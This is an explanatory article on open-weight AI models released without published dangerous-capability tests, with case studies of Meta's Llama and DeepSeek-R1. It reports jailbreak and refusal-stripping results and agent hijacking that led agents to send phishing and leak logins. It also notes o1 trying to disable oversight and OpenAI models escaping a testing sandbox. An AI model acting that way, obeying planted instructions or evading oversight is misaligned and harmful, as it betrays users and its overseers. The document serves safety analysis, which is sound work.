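# Open-weight frontier models released without published dangerous-capability testing

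## Open weights, dangerous-capability tests and what a missing report shows

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way, and the best of them come close to the strongest models that companies keep on their own servers. Several came out with little or no published evidence on whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or might escape human control. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known case. A missing report does not establish that nobody tested a model, though that may well be true of some of these.

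### Weights and access

A trained language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until they turn a prompt into a useful answer. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places AI models on a scale according to how much of them developers release. At the closed end, Google did not release its Flamingo model, and Midjourney lets people use its image model only through an application. Anthropic's Claude 4 is slightly more open because customers' software can send requests to the company's servers through an API. With GPT-5, OpenAI also lets customers train the model further for their own purposes. In all of these cases, the company keeps the weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1, and a few projects,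 such as BigScience's BLOOM, also release the training data and code.

People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers withhold the training code and data, and Meta attaches restrictive licence terms to Llama. The distinction hardly matters for questions of danger. In a Tsinghua University thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights, because the developer's control over the model ends there.

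A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The open frontier (the best models anyone can download) trails the overall frontier. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so the gap on any single dangerous skill could be wider or narrower.

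Open release lets hospitals and firms run a model without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and lets poorer research groups build on work they could never have paid for. It also lets outsiders examine the model's inner workings. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. So when a developer publishes no test results, other people can do some of the testing, but only after the weights are out.

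### What the developer gives up

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its machines, and most of its safeguards depend on that. If the company publishes the weights, people can run the model elsewhere without those safeguards.

| Control | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can watch requests for patterns of abuse | Copies run on machines the developer cannot see |
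| Identity checks and account bans | The developer chooses its users and can cut one off | Anyone who has the file has access |
| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can switch the filter off |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Recall | The developer can restore an older version or end the service | Existing copies go on working |

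Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and the model soon had more than three million downloads a month on the hosting site Hugging Face. Had testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch.

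Open weights can be partly recalled after release. Bengio and colleagues note that Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which makes it significantly harder for casual users to get. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

An open model's file retains the effects of its training, including the training that makes it decline harmful requests, but users can remove those refusals cheaply.

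Defenders of open release stress that hosted models leak too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable because nobody can revoke or update released weights. Nvidia replied that misuse is not unique to open systems. That is correct, but it does not answer Amodei's argument, which concerns what a developer can do after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a testing sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios treats this episode as a live test of Amodei's argument, but it seems a poor one because the models were under evaluation. The episode shows that a model can do damage before anyone publishes its weights.

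### Refusal and capability

A *refusal test* measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The two are easy to confuse because both use alarming prompts and give results as percentages.

Take an invented model called Heron. Its developer sends it 1,000 harmful requests and Heron declines every one, a perfect score. To see what the score leaves out, let $c$ be the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, and $s$ the share of those it then carries out competently. The share that ends in real harmful help is

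$$h = c \times s.$$

For Heron, $c = 0$, so $h = 0$ whatever the value of $s$. It would score 1,000 out of 1,000 on the refusal test whether it could complete 2 of 100 such tasks if it tried ($s = 0.02$) or 70 of them ($s = 0.7$). If someone removes the refusals, $c$ rises to 1 and $h$ becomes equal to $s$, which is 2% in the first case and 70% in the second. The refusal test measured $c$, which a downloader can change, but not $s$.

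A model that answers every harmful request with useless advice fails a refusal test badly but may endanger nobody. If a tester runs a capability test on a Heron that still refuses, every refusal counts as a failure, and the expert scores as low as its twin. A serious capability test of an open model therefore needs a version that complies. Some testers go further with *malicious fine-tuning*, training the model themselves to estimate how dangerous a hostile user could make it.

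*Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. A model that answers a short question poorly on one attempt may succeed when given software tools, time to reason and ten attempts. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little extra training and repeated reasoning raised models significantly above their advertised abilities. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise write that, for open models, tests that only send prompts and read answers give a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and that testers get a tighter upper estimate only by modifying the model as an attacker would.

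Bengio and colleagues warn that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so test results may understate their capabilities even further. The machine-learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. So even a full report would not show that a model is harmless.

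Testers use roughly three methods, which Zhang sets out. Automated benchmarks put a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model and score the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. The most direct method, and a laborious one, is the trial of *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than with the tools they already have. Suppose 40 people attempt a laboratory exercise with a search engine and 10 succeed, while 16 of another 40 succeed with the search engine and the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. (*Marginal risk* widens the comparison to a whole release: the risk it adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.)

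Most of this testing concerns a few areas:

- **Cyber.** Can the model find weaknesses in software and exploit them, and how long a chain of steps can it manage alone? According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute, a British government body, in 2025 tested the first model able to complete expert-level tasks that typically call for more than ten years of experience. Later models have gone well beyond that.
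- **Biology and chemistry.** Here testers ask about specialist knowledge and about practical help, such as working out why an experiment failed. By the institute's measure, models had by 2025 passed its expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%.
- **Loss of control.** These tests cover long stretches of work without supervision and the ability to get around monitoring.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether loss of control belongs on the list for open models. Tse and colleagues leave it out because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. But Bengio and colleagues observe that people who build on an open model inherit its flaws, including any ability to circumvent monitoring. A developer could therefore accept Tse and colleagues' point and still have good reason to test for loss of control.

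### Three cases that look alike

Developers usually publish the results of dangerous-capability tests in a technical report or a *system card*, a document released with the model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. *Published testing* means specific results, tied to a named model, that outside readers can inspect. An announcement that only mentions "rigorous safety evaluation" does not count, because readers cannot check the claim or use it to judge how dangerous the model is.

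Now suppose a strong open model appears and its documents contain no dangerous-capability results. At least three histories fit.

A developer may run the tests before release but publish the results months later, or publish only some of them, such as the cyber results without the biology results. On release day, an outsider sees that results are missing. Even if the developer publishes them later, people already have the weights by then.

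The company, a government body or a contractor may hold test results that were never published. One good reason to withhold them is that a detailed account of which biological tasks a model performs well would help someone who wants to misuse it. Less respectable reasons include fear of bad press or of helping a competitor.

**Never tested.** The developer may have lacked specialists, been in a hurry, or assumed that the model was too weak to matter.

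The best systematic review of this gap is by Casper and colleagues, who read the technical reports and model cards for ten popular models or model families. They chose the most popular one from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released language models in 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported tests of a version that the testers had modified to behave badly. The documentation for the other nine, including DeepSeek-R1, didn't mention any such tests. These tests matter most for open weights, but a developer could have run ordinary capability tests without them. Casper and colleagues warn that tests may have been done even if they aren't mentioned. They suggest that developers may not use the techniques much, may use them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work.

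How strongly a missing report suggests that a model wasn't tested depends on how often developers who test also publish. Suppose 50 of 100 releases were tested. If developers published results for 40 of those 50, 60 releases would have no report, and 10 of them would have been tested. A release without a report would then have about a 17% chance of having been tested, so it would be reasonable to suspect that it wasn't. If developers published results for only 10 of the 50, 90 releases would have no report, 40 of them tested, and the chance would be 44%, close to the original 50%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If a survey finds almost no reports, readers can't tell from it whether developers rarely test or rarely publish.

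If every developer had to publish its test results, a missing report would strongly suggest a problem. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice across several jurisdictions, found large differences between developers and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. A developer's own record is therefore a better guide. A missing report is more worrying from a developer that published results for its previous three models than from one that never publishes any. Companies also choose what to publish after they have seen the results. A reassuring result makes good publicity and an alarming one does not, so among models that were tested, those without published results may have done worse on average.

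A missing report shows only that the developer has given outsiders no evidence on which to judge the risk. Anyone who calls the model safe on the developer's word, or dangerous because the report is missing, is guessing.

### Why the order matters

Testing a hosted model before release is prudent, but a developer that skips it can still watch what happens and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues describe open release, by contrast, as a move in one direction, because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A company that waits can therefore still choose either.

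Testing before release can prevent much more harm when a model's weights are public. Suppose a model has an unnoticed dangerous ability and its misuse does harm at a steady rate. If the company hosts the model, notices the problem after one month and shuts the service down, the harm lasts one month. If the weights are public, the harm continues until the copies no longer matter, say for 24 months. A test that caught the problem before release would prevent 24 times as much harm in the second case. The steady rate overstates the harm from open weights, because defenders adapt and newer models make old ones irrelevant. The comparison also leaves out the filters and account bans that would have reduced harm from the hosted model before the shutdown, which would raise the ratio.

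Tse and colleagues go further and argue for stricter thresholds for open models, so a level of capability acceptable in a hosted model may be too high for an open one. Their argument is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models and is therefore proposing a tighter standard for its own products. Tse and colleagues still recommend only light evaluation for releases well below the frontier.

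The strongest objection to testing before release is that researchers and small firms go without a useful model in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. But without a test, a developer can only guess whether its model is that weak.

Private testing can also serve its main purpose without publication. A developer that sees a bad result can withhold the weights, and outsiders may never hear of it. When weights are released without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer got good results, got bad ones and released the weights anyway, or never tested the model.

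## Meta's Llama models and the early releases, 2023 to April 2025

Between February 2023 and April 2025, Meta released four generations of its Llama language models and published far more about the dangers of some than of others. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) states that Meta reports testing Llama for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gives neither methods nor results. That is a fair description of Llama 4 but is wrong about Llama 3.1. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it described two experiments with human participants, one on hacking and one on planning chemical and biological attacks.

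### The 2023 releases

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had put the files on a file-sharing network, where anyone could copy them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites the release to show that developers can hardly enforce limits on who uses weights once they have shared them. A company that plans to share weights with a limited group should therefore test the model as if it were publishing them. Meta's LLaMA paper reported scores for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness, but none for cyberattack or weapons capabilities.

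Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and this time almost anyone who accepted the licence could download it. Meta reported that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had attacked the model with harmful prompts. The main figure it gave, which reflects how well the model refused, was the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a forbidden answer. This fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest version over several months. Meta also wrote that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings marginal but gave no scores.

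The French start-up Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a download link. The company said that the version tuned for conversation had no moderation mechanism. In a paper the following month, it reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts when a recommended safety instruction came before each one, but a user could delete that instruction. Mistral published no dangerous-capability results.

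All of these models were weak by later standards, and a proper test would quite possibly have found little dangerous capability. But in 2023 the developers were asking the public to assume this without published test results.

### What Meta tested in Llama 3.1

The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was the first Llama close to the overall frontier. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that human raters found it about level with a version of GPT-4, and sometimes better and sometimes worse than the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

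For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 with experience of offensive security and 31 novices. Each person first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with the open internet but no language model, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405B model. Neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's fuller account of the cyber tests, mentions marginal benefits for novices.

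All participants used the model in the second stage, after some practice. That practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was, so the order of the stages does not explain why Meta found so little benefit. If the second challenge was slightly harder, though, that could have hidden a real benefit.

The size of the study is a bigger problem. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that success rates varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects. If a model truly raised the success rate from 40% to 50%, a simpler study comparing two separate groups of 31 people would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight. The rate would have to rise to roughly 73% for that study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta tested the same people twice, which helps somewhat, so these figures are only a rough guide to its own study. Still,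 a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out an uplift that a security official would care about.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. Control teams had only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant papers. Subject-matter experts scored each plan on measures such as accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and used a structured procedure to reconcile their judgements. Teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, either in the pooled results or in separate analyses by model and type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

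This was a serious study. It let the model use tools, as a real planner would, and Meta says a preliminary study and a power analysis showed that the sample was large enough. But Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders cannot work out how large an uplift the study might have missed. Meta also does not say whether the models the teams used would still refuse dangerous questions. If they did, the scores may understate how much help someone who downloaded the models could get. The study also assessed only written plans, so it could not show whether the model would help anyone carry out laboratory work.

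Meta added several automated cyber tests:

| Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing: the model tries to talk a simulated victim into a security mistake | Human raters gave the 405B model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B 1.53 | Another language model played the victim |
| Simulated ransomware attack: the 70B and 405B models work alone, over 20 and 23 runs | Both mapped the network efficiently, and every attempt to execute an exploit failed | No further training and few added tools |
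| Exploiting flaws in very small programs | The 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23% | Toy programs, far smaller than real software |

In the phishing test, Meta used versions of Llama 3 without refusal training so that refusals would not hide the models' ability. This was an early, partial case of testing an open model as an attacker would use it. Llama 3 70B played the victim and also judged the results. It rated its own attempts successful in 24% of cases, compared with 14% for the larger 405B model. This odd result makes scoring by a single model hard to trust, although the judge's persuasiveness ratings agreed well with those of four human raters on a small sample.

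The ransomware result is the most likely to be out of date. Wan and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand in which a framework for multi-step tasks significantly raised models' performance at finding software flaws. Meta's test left out such additions, and people who downloaded the weights in July 2024 can still add them. These findings all describe particular models with the tools of 2024 and are not evidence about the open models of 2026.

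### The Seoul pledge, the framework and Llama 4

In May 2024, around an international AI summit in Seoul, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The pledge, as the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* summarises it, obliged Meta to identify thresholds for "intolerable risk" and to be open with the public about them. Meta did so in February 2025. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) set three levels for its most advanced models:

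- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, and Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift but does not enable the whole scenario. Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development.

The scenarios covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One was the fully automated takeover of a company network with up-to-date software and the best available defences, for much less than the black-market price. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the cyber thresholds very high and the commitments very general. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, but found it strange that the company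 had left out the danger from AI agents acting on their own.

Meta conceded that it had no reliable number for "significant uplift". Senior managers, advised by experts, would decide whether a model met that threshold. The lack of a number probably reflected the state of the science in early 2025, but outsiders could not check the managers' decision unless Meta published the underlying results.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without publishing detailed results from dangerous-capability tests. In the model card, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed evaluations to see whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but it reported no finding. For cyber risks, it described threat modelling and purpose-built challenges and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes. The card included no scores or comparison figures,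 and no human studies like those for Llama 3.1. Meta very likely tested Llama 4, but outsiders learned less about its dangers than they had about those of Llama 3.1.

In April 2026 Meta rewrote its framework as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changing the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The earlier version also allowed release once safeguards had lowered the risk, so the change is less of a retreat than it sounds. In most places the new text replaces "uniquely enable" with the looser test "substantially contribute to", which covers more models. It also adds loss of control to the risks it covers. Meta promised a preparedness report with evaluation results for every frontier release, open or closed. For open-weight models, it said it would train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its ability. If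 Meta had applied these rules in April 2025 and counted Llama 4 as a frontier model, it would have had to publish much of what the Llama 4 card lacked.

### The marginal-risk argument

Meta measured uplift against what people could already do. The most careful defence of that approach comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who include academics and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. They judge open models by their marginal risk. One can set the argument out like this:

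1. A release is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. People who want to do harm already have other tools, so their present success rate is the starting point and not zero.
3. Defences already stop some attacks, and defenders will build new ones, sometimes with the same open models.
4. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has shown that open models add much harm once premises 2 and 3 are taken into account.
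5. Without such evidence, governments should not restrict the release of weights.

Kapoor and colleagues argue for the first four. They turn the first three into a procedure in which a study names the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what the open model adds, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states its assumptions. They scored seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may be sound but fail to show an *increase* in risk.

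A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies that found no significant increase in access to this information compared with using the internet alone. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack.

Applying their procedure, they judged the added risk from open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders had long used other tools for that. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people with little skill can use specially trained open image models to target a particular person. They found few plausible defences against this.

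I think the argument is weakest at premises 3 and 4. The low rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they need fresh evidence for every much stronger model. On premise 4, Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to characterise the added risk, which doesn't show whether that risk is small or large. Developers also produce no evidence of uplift if they never run uplift studies.

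Premise 5 is a choice about who bears the burden of proof, and Kapoor and colleagues do not make it. They say their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. The US government came closer to making that choice. A 2023 executive order told the Department of Commerce to report on open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in July 2024. NTIA also reasoned in terms of marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and remain able to act.

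Monitoring places no burden on researchers and small firms while the danger is hypothetical. But what monitors learn about a released model can only guide decisions about the next one, so monitoring depends heavily on tests before release, which were voluntary in 2024.

### Ten small steps

Suppose 10% of motivated amateurs can complete a hazardous task with a search engine. Ten open models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate by 4 percentage points. Regulators or the developers themselves allow any release that adds no more than 5 points.

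| Release | Success rate with the new model | Rise over the previous open model | Rise over the original 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Tenth | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |

If each model is compared with the one before it, all ten pass. A single model that raised the rate from 10% to 50% would have failed by a wide margin, even though the final rate is the same. This is the ratchet objection to marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also argue that successive releases can each look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially.

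The objection is stronger because uplift studies are imprecise. A study the size of Meta's would almost never detect a 4-point increase in the success rate. Ten developers could each run such a study in good faith and report no significant uplift, even though their models together raised the success rate fivefold.

Meta's 2025 framework made its critical risk level harder to reach as other companies' models improved. A model reached that level only if a scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so a rival model of equal ability would have kept it below the threshold. Meta's uplift studies also let control groups use existing AI models.

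A natural solution is to hold the baseline constant by comparing every release with what people could do at one chosen date, or without AI models at all. By that standard, the second release in the table already fails. Meta moved partly in this direction in 2026. Its revised framework counts a catastrophe as a new danger only if people could not cause it with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI. The availability of an earlier Llama therefore no longer prevents a danger from counting as new. But Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who may use existing AI models, so the baseline for those studies still moves with each release.

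A fixed baseline can also block a release that adds almost no risk. Suppose a competitor has already released a model that raises the success rate to 50%, and your model would raise it to 48%. A baseline fixed at 10% would still block your release, so researchers would lose a useful model and nobody would be safer. For one developer deciding about one model, comparing it with models already released is the right way to measure the release's effect. This comparison fails as a rule for all developers, because each can use the previous developer's release to justify its own.

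Defences also complicate the sum. If defenders lower the rate by 2 points after each release, the rate after ten releases is 30% rather than 50%. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly insist on including this reduction, since their procedure counts new defences. But then somebody has to measure the defences, and judging whether 30% is tolerable still requires a fixed limit on the total. It seems most sensible to use both comparisons, the moving one to estimate how much risk a release adds and the fixed one to decide when the accumulated risk has become too high.

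Tse and colleagues would instead base the level of evaluation on how an open model compares with the strongest closed models. An open model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. DeepSeek's later release policy relies on a similar comparison.

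The idea is practical, since serious tests are expensive and most open models are nowhere near the frontier. But the closed frontier also advances. Suppose the best closed model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks and the best open model 40%, and a year later the figures are 80% and 60%. The open model is just as far behind and still qualifies for light treatment, although a year earlier an open model that completed 60% would have matched the frontier and needed the standardised tests.

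The gap can also mislead because it leaves out refusals. A closed model that could complete 80% of the tasks but complies with only one harmful request in ten would give real help in 8% of cases, while a weaker open model with its refusals removed would give it in 60%. Kapoor and colleagues fairly warn against assuming that closed models are safe. If attackers can easily get around the hosted safeguards, the 8% rises and the difference shrinks. Using a closed model as the baseline would therefore require measuring how well its safeguards work.

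Tse and colleagues partly guard against drift by telling developers to review the cumulative trend periodically and to suspend any release that crosses an absolute "red line" in a dangerous field, however far it trails the closed frontier. These red lines serve as a fixed baseline, but a simplified evaluation may not show that a model has crossed one. A developer therefore needs at least one demanding test in each dangerous field before it can safely decide that light treatment is enough.

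## DeepSeek-R1 and the outside tests of 2025

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the model's scores in mathematics, programming and science but no results from safety tests. Outsiders ran their own safety tests within days. Most of these tests measured how easily an attacker could get R1 to answer harmful requests, and R1 did badly. Later in the year, a US government centre provided better evidence of what R1 could do in one dangerous field, hacking.

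### A downloadable rival to o1

R1 is a *reasoning model*, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, checks them and sometimes starts again. DeepSeek built it on the same base model as V3, the general-purpose model it had released a month earlier. Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for correct answers.

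In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report released with the weights, Guo, Yang and colleagues reported that the model performed comparably to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. In Codeforces programming contests, it did better than 96.3% of human contestants. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Within days, R1 had tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers.

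DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. Along with the full model of 671 billion parameters, it released six smaller ones trained on R1's output, the smallest of which can run on an ordinary laptop.

The January report by Guo and colleagues covers the training method, benchmark scores and some failed experiments, but has no section on safety. This is a serious omission when R1 is compared with o1. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that OpenAI had rated o1's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as "medium". o1 had also tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. If R1 was o1's equal, the same questions applied to it, and they were more urgent because R1's weights were public while o1 stayed on OpenAI's servers.

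In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, announced that month by a Chinese think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. According to Singer, the companies promised to run red-teaming exercises to identify severe threats, to be open about the capabilities and limitations of their frontier models, and to build internal structures that keep those models secure. Much of the language resembles the Seoul pledge that Meta had signed in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign that pledge at the summit.

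These promises are loose enough that a company could run the exercises, publish nothing and reasonably claim to have kept its word on red-teaming. The promise of openness is harder to reconcile with the January report, though DeepSeek could reply that it had disclosed much about R1's capabilities and omitted only the dangerous ones.

### How easily R1 complied

At the end of January, Cisco, the network-equipment company, published a test of R1 it had run with University of Pennsylvania researchers. The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated attack to try to get round the model's refusals, and people helped check the results. The attack worked on all 50 prompts, and the test cost less than $50.

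R1 failed on all fifty prompts, a small sample but enough to show that its failure rate was high. A model that resisted 6% of such attacks would fail all fifty only about one time in twenty, so R1's true failure rate on prompts of this kind was very probably above 94%.

The comparison with other models is less damning than the 100% suggests. According to ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*, the attack succeeded on 96% of prompts with Llama 3.1 405B, 86% with GPT-4o, 64% with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26% with o1-preview. R1 was therefore two prompts in fifty worse than Meta's open model, which could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, the other reasoning model, is far too large for that. (ITPro also gives 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That can't be the overall figure if, as it adds, the attack succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime prompts and averaged about 26% in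 the other categories.)

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have weakened R1's safeguards. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the two. Cisco sells software that protects AI applications, so it had a commercial reason to warn about R1, but DeepSeek later published figures that give some support to Cisco's suggestion.

A few days after Cisco's report, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Illusory Safety*, which tested the effect of retraining models rather than prompting them with clever wording. They found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused almost every harmful request as released. After hostile training, all four scored above 80% for the harmfulness of their answers. The first three are hosted models that customers could train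 through an API, so the weakness was not limited to DeepSeek or to open weights.

Cisco's finding that R1 refused nothing is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that its version refused almost everything before retraining. Cisco applied an attack to every prompt, while Murphy and colleagues took their starting figure from plain requests, and a refusal rate means little unless one knows how hard the tester pushed. Murphy and colleagues also retrained one of the smaller models, not the full R1, which they tested only with jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get past a model's refusals. In those tests, the full R1 seemed somewhat less robust than the others.

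The FAR.AI score comes closer to measuring capability than Cisco's, because it reflects how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model gave one. It is still a weak measure, because a language model does the scoring, and Murphy and colleagues found one retrained version that scored over 93% although its answers had become much worse.

In January 2025, the *DeepSeek Safety Report* from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security testing, reported that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output, 4 times more toxic than GPT-4o and 3 times more biased than Claude 3 Opus. The company used a different model for each comparison. It found R1 about as biased as GPT-4o and o1, so the threefold gap appears only because Claude 3 Opus did unusually well. The ratios also don't show the underlying rates. "11 times" could mean 11% compared with 1%, or 99% compared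 with 9%.

Enkrypt AI rated R1's risk "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content after finding that the model readily produced material on these subjects when prompted. This was the only early headline finding to name weapons of mass destruction, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding that R1 helps people build them. The rating did not establish whether the material was accurate or more useful than a textbook, which an uplift study would test.

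In September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models but still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

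CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which someone plants instructions in the material an AI agent is working on to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Hijacking is likely to harm the person who deployed the model, whereas a jailbreak helps a user who wants to harm someone else.

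President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI had built some of the benchmarks privately with universities and other agencies, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Even so, a gap between 94% and 8% is hard to attribute to the choice of test, particularly since Cisco had found much the same weakness in January.

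These refusal results would be alarming for a hosted chatbot, but they matter less for downloadable weights than the press coverage implied. The American models in CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, whose weights are also downloadable, and a good refusal score for that model would hold only until somebody retrained it. The results were most useful to firms that planned to build R1 into a product unmodified, and to anyone worried about casual users who would never modify a model.

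### What the models could do

CAISI measured capability as well as compliance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists DeepSeek's scores beside those of Kimi, a newer open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. The figures below, from that evaluation, are percentages of tasks solved. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws, and Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions.

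| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 | 81.3 |
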